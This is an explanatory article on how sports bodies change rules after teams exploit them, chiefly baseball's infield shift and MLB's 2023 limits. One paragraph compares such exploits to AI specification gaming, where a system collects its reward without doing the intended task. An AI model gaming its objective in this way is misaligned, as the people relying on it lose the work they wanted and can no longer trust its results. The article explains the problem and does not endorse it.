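# How sports governing bodies rewrite rules after teams find strategies that exploit them

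## Rules, exploits and the bodies that write the rules

A sports governing body is an organisation that writes and enforces the rules of a sport or a league. Major League Baseball (MLB) governs the top level of professional baseball in North America, the National Basketball Association (NBA) governs the top level of basketball there, and the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) governs Formula One motor racing. A governing body usually also appoints the officials and punishes teams that break the rules, and it has an interest in how many people want to watch.

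Teams read the rules looking for an advantage. Many employ statisticians or engineers to help, and they occasionally find a strategy that the rules permit but the rule-makers never wanted. Baseball teams crowded their infielders onto one side of the field. Basketball teams deliberately fouled poor free-throw shooters, or lost games to get a better draft pick. Formula One engineers built parts that passed the official test but behaved differently on the track. Each time, the governing body had to decide whether the strategy was a problem and, if so, how to change the rule without creating a new problem.

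### Exploits, cheating and good play

An exploit is a strategy that the written rules allow, or do not clearly forbid, but that defeats a purpose the rules were meant to serve. In a famous example from cricket, on 1 February 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball of a one-day match to draw level with Australia. A batter scores six by hitting the ball over the boundary without a bounce. Australia's captain, Greg Chappell, told the bowler, his brother Trevor, to roll the ball along the ground underarm so that the batter could not hit a six. Kendall and Lenten (2016), in *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, a survey of rules that misfired in many sports, note that underarm bowling was legal in that tournament, although the rules for international Test matches already banned it. The International Cricket Council then banned it in limited-overs cricket as "being against the spirit of the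 game".

The spirit of the game means the purposes and shared expectations that the written rules are meant to serve. The idea is vague, and philosophers of sport have competing theories of it, but people inside a sport often recognise a breach at once, as Australia's own wicketkeeper did when he shook his head at his captain's order to bowl underarm in 1981.

Cheating, such as secretly roughening the ball with sandpaper, breaks a rule and depends on nobody noticing. Chappell broke no rule and acted in front of the television cameras. Brian Rose, captain of the English county side Somerset, even asked the Test and County Cricket Board beforehand and knew that the laws allowed his plan. In May 1979 his team was sure of a quarter-final place in a one-day competition as long as it did not lose heavily to Worcestershire, so Rose ended Somerset's innings after one over, with one run on the board.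 Worcestershire needed ten balls to win. The match took 18 minutes, including a ten-minute break between innings, and some spectators had not yet found their seats. The Board expelled Somerset by 17 votes to 1 for bringing the game into disrepute. Kendall and Lenten call this a rare case of a sanction where nobody had broken a rule. More often, the result stands and the governing body changes the rule.

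Telling an exploit from ordinary good play is harder, since both are legal and both can surprise the people who wrote the rules. In baseball, a pitcher who throws four balls outside the strike zone (the area over home plate where the pitcher is supposed to aim) must let the batter walk to first base. The rule appears to penalize inaccuracy, but pitchers have long walked dangerous hitters on purpose, giving up one base to avoid the risk of something worse. Kendall and Lenten assume that the rule's writers did not intend this, and say it now seems an accepted part of the game. An unintended use of a rule is therefore an exploit only when it undermines something the rule was meant to protect, and people can disagree about whether it does.

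### Why rules leave room for exploits

Rule-makers can seldom write their purpose directly into a rule, because officials have no way to measure it, so they use a measurable proxy instead. At the 2012 Olympics, the rules of the team sprint in track cycling gave a team a fresh start if a rider fell or had a mechanical fault. The purpose, presumably, was to save teams from losing through bad luck, and a fall is a decent proxy for bad luck as long as riders are trying not to fall. Philip Hindes of Great Britain made a poor start, fell, got his restart, and said afterwards that he had crashed on purpose. The British later attributed the remark to a misunderstanding, since English was not his first language. The result stood, though the team in second place suggested that the rules needed to change.

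Once riders can gain from falling, officials can infer little about luck from a fall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

The organisers could have written the purpose into the rule and granted restarts only for genuine accidents. But officials would then have to judge a rider's intent within moments, and riders would not know in advance whether they would get a restart. A proxy is easier to apply consistently, but somebody may exploit it.

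The gap between proxy and purpose matters more because administrators and competitors want different things. Kendall and Lenten point out that administrators want to entertain the public, keep the sport profitable and help it grow, and that these aims compete with one another. A competitor typically has one aim, to win. Athletes also want records, fame and sponsorship, but these all depend on winning. Some would like to play attractively as well, but may still think administrators are responsible for rewarding attractive play. On that view, a team that wins but bores the crowd has done its job, and any fault lies with the administrators.

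### Who has to agree to a rule change

A governing body can rarely rewrite a rule alone or immediately, and its freedom to do so varies widely between sports.

In baseball, a labour contract governs how the league changes its rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that until 2022 MLB had to give a year's notice before changing an on-field rule without the approval of the players' union. The labour agreement for 2022–2026, which the union, the MLBPA, publishes in full, set up a Competition Committee for any playing rule that significantly affects the players' working conditions. Its eleven voting members are six appointees of the commissioner's office, four active players appointed by the union and one umpire appointed by the umpires' association. A simple majority decides, so the league's six appointees can carry any change if they vote together. After the committee recommends a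 change, the league has up to 45 days to consult the union before the final vote, and the committee must announce the new rule before players report for spring training. The whole process can fit into one winter. MLB (2023) announced one set of changes on 21 December 2023 and applied them from the following spring. Miller (2026) reported in *Major League Baseball to enter lockout after collective bargaining dispute* that the agreement expired on 1 December 2026 and the owners moved to lock the players out. The committee's future shape depends on the next contract.

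NBA players help propose rule changes but don't vote on them. Proposals come from a competition committee that, according to theScore, includes players and union representatives as well as coaches, team governors, executives and referees. The Board of Governors then decides. Under the NBA's *Constitution*, each team has one governor, who may not be a player. A change to the playing rules has needed a two-thirds majority of that board, as in the vote covered by ESPN's *NBA's board of governors passes rule changes for upcoming season*. Approval can be quick. When the league widened the scope of video review on some out-of-bounds plays, the committee recommended the change one week, the governors approved it the next, and it took effect that season, according to Associated Press' *NBA expands permissible scope of coach's challenge reviews on some out-of-bounds plays*. Preparation can take much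 longer. Before the governors adopted a rule against fouls that stop a fast break, they reviewed data from the G League, the NBA's development league, which had used the same rule since the 2018–19 season.

Formula One moves more slowly, at least on paper, because a new technical rule can force teams to redesign their cars. The FIA's World Motor Sport Council makes the changes, and the FIA's *International Sporting Code* (2026) sets the timetable. The FIA must publish a technical change by 30 June, and the change takes effect no earlier than the following 1 January. If the FIA expects the change to substantially affect the cars' design or the balance of performance between them, the earliest date is a year later. Teams therefore get at least six months' notice of an ordinary change and eighteen months' notice of a substantial one. In June 2026, for example, the Council ratified changes for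 both 2027 and 2028, as reported in Formula 1's *FIA's WMSC ratifies F1 regulatory changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026).

Some rule changes can take effect earlier than the calendar normally allows. A change made for safety can apply immediately. Any other change can come early if every competitor agrees or, in exceptional circumstances, if a majority agrees and the FIA considers the change essential to safeguard the championship. In 2026 the teams, the engine manufacturers, the FIA and the championship's commercial management unanimously agreed on a package that would apply from the next race, in Miami, according to Motorionline's *F1 2026 regulation changes approved* (2026). Because early changes normally need unanimity, a team that benefits from an exploit can delay the fix by refusing consent, unless the FIA can invoke safety or the exceptional-circumstances clause.

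Before a proposal reaches the Council, it normally goes through the F1 Commission, where the teams vote alongside the FIA and FOM. Motorsport.com reported in *FIA and F1 agree new five-year Concorde Governance Agreement* that from 2026 the FIA and FOM together need only four of the eleven teams' votes for a normal majority, down from six, and six for a super majority, down from eight. The Council still makes the final decision. After the Commission's June meeting, the FIA (2026) noted that all the changes needed the Council's approval.

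Football has the most regular timetable for changing its rules. The International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes the Laws of the Game for the whole world. The associations of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have one vote each, and the world federation, FIFA, has four on behalf of all the others. IFAB explains that a motion needs three-quarters of the votes, or six of the eight. FIFA can therefore block any change, but needs the support of at least two British associations to pass one. According to IFAB's published schedule, proposals must arrive by 1 October, the annual general meeting votes on them in February or March, and changes normally take effect on 1 July, nine months after the deadline. Competitions already under way may adopt the changes earlier or wait until they finish. IFAB (2026) announced that its February 2026 meeting had approved measures against time-wasting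 for use at that summer's World Cup.

On these timetables, a team that finds an exploit mid-season can usually expect to keep using it until the season ends.

### A short case: the rushed behind

In Australian football, a new rule led to an exploit and then a repair within three years. A team scores six points (a goal) by kicking the ball between two tall central posts, and one point (a behind) if the ball passes between a central post and a shorter outer one. A defender may also put the ball over his own scoring line. The attackers then get one point for a "rushed behind", and the defending side gets the ball and kicks it back into play.

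Conceding a rushed behind is often a good choice for a defender in trouble. If the attackers have a better than one-in-six chance of a goal, giving up the single point loses fewer points on average than playing on, even before counting the value of having the ball. The one-point penalty therefore doesn't deter a defender under enough pressure.

In 2006 the Australian Football League (AFL) allowed the player restarting the game after a behind to kick without waiting for the goal umpire to finish waving the flags. The wait had given the attacking side time to get into position, so removing it made possession after a behind more useful. Kendall and Lenten believe that the change made rushed behinds more frequent over the next two years. They don't report a measured effect, but the direction makes sense because a rushed behind still conceded only one point while defenders gained more from it.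 In the 2008 Grand Final, Hawthorn conceded 11 rushed behinds and still beat Geelong. For 2009 the league barred players from rushing a behind unless they were under immediate pressure from an opponent.

The amendment kept the one-point concession and the quick restart but added a condition that required umpires to judge what counts as immediate pressure. If Kendall and Lenten are right about the cause, the league was also fixing a side effect of its own earlier rule, and they suspect that some of the AFL's many rule changes arose this way. They count 51 rule changes in the two decades after the AFL set up its Rules Committee in 1994, against 17 in the two decades before. Unintended consequences can explain only part of that rise, because the new committee also set out to clean up and speed up the game, and the previous governing council had needed a double majority to change a rule.

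Artificial intelligence researchers call a very similar problem specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Developers often train an AI system with a numerical reward as a proxy for what they want, much as the one-point behind was a proxy for the harm of conceding a score. A system can collect the reward without doing the task, like the robot arm that flipped a toy brick over instead of stacking it on another. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which is close to the view of the athlete who thinks that incentives are the administrators' business. They also expect accurate specification to matter more as algorithms improve, since a stronger system can find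 gaps that a weaker one would miss. Sports administrators have faced skilled and motivated opponents of this kind for over a century, and much of what they tried, including the fixes that went wrong, is on the public record.

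## How data analysis produced the infield shift

Until 2023, baseball's rules let infielders stand almost anywhere in fair territory. They mostly kept to the same four spots until teams had enough data to work out where each batter was likely to hit the ball. Teams then began moving infielders toward those areas, and this infield shift spread for more than a decade before MLB restricted it.

### Where the fielders stand

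A batter at home plate has first base diagonally to his right, second base straight ahead and third base diagonally to his left. When he hits a ground ball, he runs to first base and is out if a fielder gets the ball there before him. Four infielders guard against ground balls. Traditionally, the first and second basemen stand to the right of second base and the shortstop and third baseman stand to the left, with three outfielders behind them.

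Batting average is hits divided by official at-bats, which leave out walks. A .250 hitter gets a hit in a quarter of his at-bats, and a "point" is .001. BABIP, the batting average on balls in play, also leaves out strikeouts and home runs, because fielders can't affect them. On-base percentage is the share of a batter's plate appearances (turns at the plate) in which he reaches base by a hit, a walk or being hit by a pitch. A defence can therefore lower a batter's BABIP but still let him reach base more often if it walks him more.

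Many batters tend to "pull" the ball, which means hitting it towards the side of the field they stand on when batting. A left-handed batter pulls to the right, towards first base. The infield shift puts three or more infielders on the pull side.

Left-handed hitters were the main target because the fielders on their pull side have a short throw to first base. Those fielders can therefore play deeper and cover more ground, as Sports Illustrated's *MLB Is About to Become Much More Exciting* explains. A second baseman normally stands 130 to 160 feet from home plate against a left-handed hitter, according to MLB's glossary entry *Fielding Alignments*. In a shift, he might catch a line drive 210 feet out, in right field.

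The shift leaves the defence in a worse position against a right-handed batter than against a left-handed one. The throw to first base from the pull side is long, and the only infielder left on the other side is the first baseman, who has to stay near his base to receive throws. Pavitt (2024) points out in *Plummeting Batting Averages Are Due to Far More Than Infield Shifting* that against a left-hander, the only infielder opposite the pull side is usually the shortstop, who has the most range of any infielder.

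### From a map of hits to a place to stand

The basic tool is a spray chart, a map of where a batter's past hits and outs landed. Companies first compiled these from video. From 2015, MLB's tracking system, Statcast, also recorded the speed and angle of balls off the bat. An analyst can use these records to estimate how likely the batter is to hit the ball in each direction, then look for the arrangement of fielders that gives up the fewest expected hits.

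In an example with invented numbers, a left-handed batter hits 100 ground balls, 75 to the right of second base and 25 to the left. With two infielders on each side, 24% of the balls on either side get through, so he gets 24 hits. If a third infielder moves to the right, 12% get through there and 48% get through on the left. The batter then gets 9 hits on the right and 12 on the left, 21 in all. The shift saves three hits per hundred ground balls, even though his hits to the left double from 6 to 12.

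Whether the shift reduces hits depends on how often the batter pulls the ball. If he pulls a share *p* of his ground balls, the shift allows 12*p* + 48(1 − *p*) hits per hundred, which drops below 24 once *p* exceeds two-thirds. For a right-hander, the threshold rises to three-quarters if 60% of the balls he hits to the right side get past the first baseman, who has to stay near his base. Pavitt reports that the data company Sports Info Solutions used a higher threshold, advising against shifting on right-handers who pulled less than 80% of their balls to the infield.

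Working models place each fielder at a point on the field, and some minimise expected runs instead of hits, since a ball down the foul line may be worth two bases. The Pittsburgh Pirates gave this problem to a university mathematics class, whose work appears in *Optimizing Defensive Alignments in Major League Baseball* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2021). Harris, Bouzarth and colleagues at Furman University built a similar model in *Swing Shift*. One of them, Andrew Hartley, told the university's news site that a team needs only three infielders when nobody is on base.

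The fielders also had to remember where to go. The Los Angeles Dodgers were among the first teams to give them laminated cards for their back pockets, with a new set for each pitcher, according to Sports Illustrated's *One Contender Will Be Hurt More Than the Rest*. In 2016 the New York Mets complained that the Dodgers had used laser measuring devices on the field before a game. MLB replied that the devices were illegal only during play.

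### From Tampa Bay to the whole league

In 1946 Cleveland's player-manager, Lou Boudreau, used a shift against Ted Williams, one of the best hitters in history, by moving nearly his whole defence to the right of second base. Williams mostly kept swinging as before, and his career average fell by about 16 points after the shifting began, according to MLB's history *What is a defensive shift?* (2019). For decades afterwards, teams used the shift only against a few left-handed sluggers.

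The Tampa Bay Rays, with Andrew Friedman running the front office and Joe Maddon managing, expanded the use of the shift. From 2008 they positioned fielders according to each hitter, each pitcher and their recent form, as MLB's *Maddon has Cubs more selective in shifting* (2016) recounts. Opponents' batting average on balls in play (BABIP) against them from 2008 to 2014 was .282, the lowest in baseball, when the league's was .298. Friedman then moved to the Dodgers, who ranked 24th of 30 teams in shifting in 2015 and first every year from 2019 to 2022. The Dodgers' BABIP allowed from 2015 to 2022 was also the lowest in baseball.

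Those records impressed other teams, but they are weak evidence of the shift's effect. Sports Illustrated notes that both teams had good pitchers, who induce weak contact, and Friedman also credited good defenders and outfield positioning. The St Louis Cardinals had the third-lowest BABIP allowed from 2019 to 2022 while ranking 26th in shifting.

The Milwaukee Brewers used 22 shifts in 2010 and 170 in 2011, and by one measure their infielders improved by 56 runs, which Bill James Online valued at five or six wins. This looked like even more persuasive evidence for the shift, but to account for the whole gain, each shift would have had to save a third of a run, far more than any later study found. Three of the four infielders had ranked last or next to last at their positions in 2010, so some improvement was likely anyway.

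Pitchers slowed the shift's spread because they hated watching a routine ground ball roll through a spot where a fielder used to stand. Before the 2014 season, Castrovince reported in *Shift is on* that Detroit manager Jim Leyland had left the decision to his pitchers, while the Cardinals had held back until they could get young pitchers used to the idea in the minor leagues. Even so, shifts on balls in play rose from 2,357 in 2011 to 17,733 in 2015, according to the Associated Press.

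The rates below come from counts in Markes, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Causal effect of the infield shift in the MLB*. Each rate is the share of plate appearances in which the defence had three infielders on one side for at least one pitch.

| Season | Left-handed batters | Right-handed batters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 2016 | 26% | 8% | 14% |
| 2017 | 25% | 7% | 13% |
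| 2018 | 32% | 11% | 19% |
| 2019 | 45% | 18% | 28% |
| 2020 | 55% | 26% | 37% |
| 2021 | 55% | 20% | 32% |
| 2022 | 54% | 22% | 34% |

The counts leave out switch-hitters and players with incomplete tracking data. MLB's glossary gives higher figures for 2022: 62% for left-handers and 38% overall.

### Why batters did not hit to the empty side

The obvious reply to a shift is a bunt, in which the batter holds the bat still and taps the ball softly towards the empty side. The Daily Herald (2018) reported that 73% of 59 bunt attempts away from the shift succeeded in 2015, as did 76% of 62 attempts in part of the 2018 season. Soft ground balls to the same side succeeded 49% of the time. Hitters hardly ever tried bunting, even though teams shifted in more than 40,000 plate appearances in 2018.

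Those success rates overstate how well bunting works, because they come from batters who chose when to bunt. Baseball Prospectus' *Bunt Joey Bunt* calculated what would happen if Joey Gallo, a left-handed slugger, bunted every time he batted. With a 42.3% chance of putting each attempt in play, he would get a bunt in play before striking out 80.8% of the time. Multiplying that by 58.2%, the share of bunts in play against the shift that became hits, gives a batting average of .470, with nearly all the hits being singles.

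A hitter who bunts against the shift gives up the chance of a home run. Suppose, using invented values, that a single is worth 0.4 runs and an out loses 0.25. A bunt that succeeds with probability *q* is then worth 0.4*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) runs. For an average hitter, whose swings are worth zero by definition, bunting is better than swinging once *q* passes 38%. For a star whose average swing is worth 0.08 runs more, *q* has to pass 51%. FanGraphs' *The Truth About Bunting* cites a similar calculation by the analyst Tom Tango, with a break-even point a little over half. The hitters who faced the most shifts were often those with the most power, and they had usually had little practice at bunting.

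The defence could also respond. Kyle Seager of the Seattle Mariners told the Daily Herald that the third baseman usually stayed close until there were two strikes. A foul bunt would then be an out, so the third baseman could move. In a game described in FanGraphs' *More About Bunting and Beating the Shift*, two bunt attempts by Chris Davis drew the third baseman only a few steps over. Melville, Wise and colleagues, in *Optimizing Baseball Fielder Positioning with Consideration for Adaptable Hitters*, model this contest as a zero-sum game in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. In such a game, a threat to bunt can be valuable if the defence believes it and moves a fielder back in response.

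Some batters probably lost value by stubbornly refusing to bunt against the shift. Fenichel (2020), in *To Bunt or Not To Bunt*, calculated expected runs for individual players and found that bunting against it was almost always the better choice. That conclusion is easier to accept for ordinary hitters than for sluggers, and nobody knows how often bunts would have succeeded if every team had prepared for them.

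Swinging normally but aiming the other way also had a drawback, since a batter who beat the shift this way would have given up his most valuable hits. Pavitt reports that from 2008 to 2022, pulled fly balls and line drives produced a .612 batting average and 1.356 bases per at-bat, against .388 and 0.640 for those hit to the middle or the opposite side.

Pitchers made hitting to the opposite field even harder. Sports Illustrated reports that between 2017 and 2022 right-handers threw 49% more cutters to left-handed hitters. These pitches move in on the hitter's hands and are very hard to hit to the opposite field. It is less clear how much pitchers changed their aim in general. Pavitt describes a move towards inside pitches, but Russell Carleton, an analyst at the website Baseball Prospectus, found in data from 2015 to 2017 that pitchers facing shifted batters favoured neither side of the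 plate and just avoided the middle.

Many hitters adapted by hitting the ball over the infielders' heads. In Pavitt's figures, the average angle of the ball off the bat against altered infield alignments rose from 11.7 degrees in 2015 to 13.4 degrees in 2017. The New York Yankees' left-handers took this furthest in 2022. They led the majors in fly balls and pulled balls and hit .214, and nearly a quarter of their hits were home runs.

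### Did the shift take away hits?

According to Pavitt, batters from 2015 to 2022 hit .240 against a full shift and .252 with no shift. Their batting average on balls in play (BABIP) was .279 against the shift and .300 without it. In 2022, the BABIP gap was 25 points.

Some of the gap reflects which hitters teams chose to shift against. These tended to be big, slow power hitters, whose BABIP would be low against any defence because they get few infield singles and their home runs don't count towards it. The bias runs the other way on measures that reward power, such as weighted on-base average, which counts each way of reaching base according to its value in runs. Left-handers' weighted on-base average was slightly higher against the full shift (.319) than without it (.315), but Pavitt warns that this comparison misleads because teams shifted against better hitters.

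Early research had a cruder selection problem. John Dewan and Ben Jedlovec studied the ten hitters who saw the most shifts in 2010 and 2011, but left out two who had beaten the shift by bunting. The other eight lost 51 points of batting average on ground balls, short line drives and bunts. Dropping three more, including David Ortiz, raised the loss to 61 points. Ortiz had hit slightly better against the shift. After the baseball writer Bill James objected, Dewan conceded in Bill James Online that Ortiz belonged in the study.

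A better comparison uses each batter as his own baseline. Carleton (2018) took hitters with at least 100 plate appearances against an unshifted defence and calculated how many hits they should have had against the full shift if it made no difference. From 2015 to 2017, the full shift lowered their BABIP by about eight points, a smaller drop than the raw averages suggest.

### Carleton's objection: the walks

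Carleton then counted everything else that happened in those plate appearances. The full shift had taken away 493 singles, but the same batters had drawn 574 more walks than expected. He added up the run value of every outcome and found that they had produced 199 more runs than expected over about 49,500 plate appearances. The full shift was apparently losing runs for the defence, even though it was good at fielding ground balls.

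He also tested the hitters for whom the shift was designed, those who saw it at least 250 times in a season. For them he reversed the comparison, using their results against the shift to predict how they would do without it. Without it, they did 58 runs better than predicted in 9,975 plate appearances, so the shift was working against them, though it was not working against any group that saw fewer shifts.

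In a follow-up at Baseball Prospectus, Carleton looked for the cause of the walks. The share of pitches outside the strike zone was about two percentage points higher with the shift on, and Carleton suspected that pitchers were uneasy about the gap behind them. The timing of the shifts did not seem to explain the walks. Teams tended to shift before a plate appearance reached the point where a walk was likely. They also did not favor situations with runners on base, when a walk does less harm than a single, since 71% of full shifts came with the bases empty, against 57% of standard alignments.

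In 2020 he found that he had misread part of the evidence. In Baseball Prospectus' *The Mirror Told Me I Was Backward*, he split the results for 2015 to 2019 by batting side, as the analyst Russell Eassom had done before him. Against the shift, walks rose by about one percentage point for both groups. Left-handers also struck out more and hit fewer singles, and the shift reduced scoring by 0.007 runs per plate appearance. Right-handers struck out much less and hit for more power, and the shift increased scoring by 0.018 runs per plate appearance. Teams' losses against right-handers had been offsetting their small gains against left-handers.

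Markes and colleagues provide a stronger test. They used data from 2015 to 2022 and measured the change in run expectancy, the average number of runs a team goes on to score in an inning given the runners on base and the number of outs. For each plate appearance they took run expectancy afterwards, subtracted run expectancy beforehand and added any runs scored. A walk counts in this measure just as a single does, so extra walks would show up as a cost. They estimated the effect only for plate appearances in which teams actually shifted, and did so in three ways:

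- **Matching** paired each shifted plate appearance with up to three unshifted ones from the same season that had looked about equally likely to draw a shift, judging by the batter and pitcher.
- **Weighting** kept all the unshifted plate appearances but gave more weight to those that resembled the shifted ones.
- **Instrumental variables** used the fact that some teams liked shifting more than others. If a team's taste for shifting affects results only through the shift, comparing keen and reluctant teams can reveal its effect even when the data omit some differences between batters.

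The weighting estimate was −0.012 runs per plate appearance for left-handers (95% confidence interval −0.018 to −0.007) and practically zero for right-handers. Matching gave similar answers. The instrumental-variable estimates were larger and less precise, and they were the only ones in which the shift also appeared to work against right-handers. They are the least trustworthy, because the Dodgers shifted more than anyone and, by Friedman's account, also gained from good defenders and outfield positioning. Markes and colleagues found no link between a team's shifting and its pitchers' BABIP, but that is only a partial check.

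Carleton's objection is therefore partly right. Walks rose, but the shift still saved runs against left-handers even after counting the extra walks. By most estimates, it did not help against right-handers and may have hurt. Teams seem to have noticed, since they shifted less against right-handers in 2021 than in 2020.

The shift saved few runs. A team sends at least 27 batters to the plate in a full game, and at the peak perhaps six would have been left-handers facing a shift. At 0.012 runs each, that is about 0.07 runs a game; Markes and colleagues put the upper limit at about 0.1. Over a 162-game season, that adds up to roughly 11 to 16 runs, and by a common rule of thumb ten runs are worth one win. A front office would gladly do some data analysis to gain an extra win, even though a spectator would struggle to notice a tenth of a run per game.

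The shift also cannot explain most of the fall in batting averages that people blamed on it. The league's batting average fell from .268 in 2007 to .243 in 2022, and its BABIP fell by 13 points. If Carleton's later estimates are right (left-handers lose 16 points of BABIP when facing a shift, and right-handers lose 6), the shift rates of 2022 imply a league-wide loss of only about four points. Pavitt attributes much of the rest of the fall in batting average to strikeouts, the fashion for fly balls and changes in the outfield. Centre fielders, for instance, moved back 12 feet between 2015 and 2020, and batters lost 40 points of BABIP on balls hit towards them.

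## The 2023 limits on the shift and what they changed

Since the 2023 season, MLB has barred teams from putting three infielders on one side of second base. Left-handed batters, the main targets of the shift, have improved relative to right-handed batters, but the league as a whole gets hits at almost the same rate as in 2022.

### The rule and its penalty

The limits are in Rule 5.02(c), which the MLBPA has posted along with the rest of the rulebook. They have three parts:

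- All four infielders must stand within the boundary of the infield when the pitcher is on the rubber, the slab he throws from.
- At least two of them must be entirely on each side of second base.
- The team must name the two infielders who play on each side, and they may not switch sides during the game unless a substitute replaces one of them.

The boundary keeps the second baseman out of right field. The ban on switching sides stops a team from moving its best infielder to whichever side the batter is more likely to hit to. As MLB notes in *Defensive Shift Limits (2023 rule change)*, a team may still bring an outfielder into the infield or the shallow outfield, but it can't use four outfielders, because that would leave only three infielders.

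A comment attached to the rule states that its purpose is to prevent the defence from stacking one side in anticipation of where the batter will hit the ball. It also instructs umpires to penalise any fielder who, in their judgement, is trying to get around that purpose. Teams began looking for ways around the rule before the first season started. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *MLB curtails infield shift, hopes for more singles, speed* (2023), they asked MLB whether an infielder could start in a legal position and run across second base, or back onto the outfield grass, during the pitch. MLB said no to both, but it said yes when they asked whether the left fielder could move to short right field and leave left field empty. Morgan Sword, an MLB executive vice president, said of umpires, "They'll know if a team is trying to break the spirit of the rule."

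The original penalty was an automatic ball, one of the four needed for a walk. The batting team could decline it and keep the result of the play. For 2025, MLB made the penalty harsher when the misplaced fielder is the first to touch the ball. The batter may now take first base, any runners move up one base, and the fielder is charged with an error (MLB Trade Rumors, *MLB passes two small rule changes*, 2025). In one 2025 play, an infielder violated the rule just by having his heel on the outfield grass before the pitch (Baseball Rules Academy, 2025).

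Umpires had seldom needed the old penalty, and Dodger Blue's *MLB Implementing Two Rule Changes Ahead Of 2025 Season* (2025) counts just two violations in 2024. But according to Larry Brown Sports, some teams had been placing a fielder, usually the shortstop, too close to second base. The old penalty gave them little reason to be careful. If an umpire caught a misplaced shortstop making an out, the batter got a ball instead and the pitcher could still retire him, whereas the new penalty gives the batter first base.

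### A trial that found almost nothing

MLB had tried the limits in the minor leagues first. In the first half of 2021, Double-A, two levels below the majors, required all four infielders to keep both feet in the dirt. In the second half it also required two infielders on each side of second base. Baseball America's *Banning Shifts Had Almost No Effect On Batted Ball Outcomes* reports that the batting average on balls in play was .309 in 2018 and .305 in 2019, when teams could position their fielders as they liked, and .307 and .308 in the two halves of 2021. Kevin Randel, who managed the Double-A team in Pensacola, said that it "all kind of evened out". His fielders gave up some hits that a shift would have prevented, but stopped other balls that would have gone through the gap a shift leaves open.

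The trial ruled out a large gain at Double-A but could easily have missed a small one. Baseball America notes that minor-league teams shifted less than major-league teams, so a ban had less to undo. Even in the majors, the 2022 shift rates implied a loss of only about four points of league BABIP. Half a Double-A season has very roughly 45,000 balls in play, so luck alone typically moves the difference between two halves by about three points.

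Other changes from year to year can also be larger than an effect of that size. In 2022 MLB extended the limits to two lower levels, and BABIP fell by seven points at High-A and six at Low-A. At Double-A, which already had the limits, it rose by three. Comparing these changes would suggest that the limits lowered BABIP by nine or ten points, which is hard to believe. Figures from the Arizona Fall League, a short autumn league for prospects, are equally misleading in the other direction. BABIP there was 15 points higher in 2021, with the limits, than in 2019, but it had dropped by 14 points between 2018 and 2019, when there were no limits.

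MLB went ahead with the limits hoping for more hits, but that hope can't have rested on the trial. The league wanted an extra hit or two per game. The two teams in a major-league game put about 48 balls in play, so even one extra hit would require BABIP to rise by about 20 points, several times the increase that most research on the shift implied.

But MLB had other aims. Kennedy-Shaffer (2024), in *The Effects of Major League Baseball's Ban on Infield Shifts*, says the league hoped to increase offence and restore the look of the game. Infielders would also have to cover more ground, so speed and agility would matter more. The trial's BABIP figures had no bearing on the game's look or the value of speed and agility, and a rule about where fielders stand is certain to change how the field looks. MLB could also outvote the players on the Competition Committee. The league would probably have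 wanted the rule for its appearance alone, and treated extra hits as a bonus that the trial had not ruled out.

### Left-handers against right-handers

League BABIP rose from .290 in 2022 to .297 in 2023, the first season of the limits, according to Baseball Prospectus. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule, because MLB introduced a pitch clock and larger bases in the same season, and BABIP varies from year to year.

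Kennedy-Shaffer, a biostatistician at Yale, dealt with this using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Left-handed batters were the affected group because teams had shifted against them far more often. Right-handers played under the same pitch clock, with the same ball and in the same weather. If those things affected both groups equally, any extra gain for left-handers should come from the limits on the shift. The comparison covers only plate appearances with nobody on base, when teams shifted most.

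| Bases empty | 2022 | 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABIP, left-handed | .275 | .287 | +12 |
| BABIP, right-handed | .291 | .294 | +3 |
| On-base percentage, left-handed | .299 | .315 | +15 |
| On-base percentage, right-handed | .303 | .309 | +6 |

Left-handers' BABIP rose by 12 points and right-handers' by three, changes that Kennedy-Shaffer calculated before rounding. The estimated effect of the rule on BABIP is therefore nine points, and the estimate for on-base percentage is the same.

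This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but Kennedy-Shaffer repeated the calculation for earlier seasons back to 2015, except the shortened 2020 season. None of those seasons had a shift rule, so the estimates should be near zero. They centred on zero and were generally small, which makes it less likely that the nine-point estimate for 2023 is ordinary variation.

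The last two of these placebo years are less reassuring, because left-handers lost ground to right-handers in both 2021 and 2022. Kennedy-Shaffer suggests that more shifting and better positioning may have been responsible. If so, left-handers would probably have kept falling behind without the rule, and nine points is an underestimate. But in the counts that Markes and colleagues used, the share of left-handers' plate appearances with a shift barely moved between 2021 and 2022, so more shifting can't explain the second drop, although better positioning might. If left-handers were partly unlucky in 2022, some of their recovery would have happened without the rule, and nine points is too high.

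The same comparison between 2023 and 2024 gives a change of −0.001, so left-handers kept their gain. This counts against 2023 having been a lucky year for them, though 2022 may still have been an unlucky one. Ground balls give more direct evidence. MLB's article *Lefty batters are dominating in 2026. Here's why* (2026) reports that left-handers hit .147 on ground balls to the pull side in 2022. They have hit at least .179 in every season since, and were hitting .184 in August 2026. The extra infielder used to field these balls, so it is hard to see what other than the limits on the shift would have raised the average so much and kept it there.

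Right-handers are an imperfect comparison group because they had faced some shifts too. If the limits helped them, subtracting their gain understates the effect of the limits. The error is probably small, since Carleton's later estimate implies that shifts in 2022 lowered right-handers' BABIP by only about one point overall.

The on-base percentage result warrants more caution because part of it came from walks. Left-handers' walk rate rose by half a percentage point relative to right-handers', which by itself could raise on-base percentage by as much as five points. Carleton had found that walks were more common when the shift was on, so one would expect a ban to reduce them. In 2024 the relative walk rate fell back somewhat, and Kennedy-Shaffer thinks pitchers may have changed how they approached left-handers.

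Even taken at face value, a nine-point rise in on-base percentage for left-handers batting with the bases empty has a small effect on the whole league. They took 23.3% of all plate appearances in 2023, so if the rule had no effect in other situations, it would have raised the league's on-base percentage by about two points. That is about one more batter on base in every 500 plate appearances, or one every six or seven games.

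### Corey Seager and the players who were not shifted

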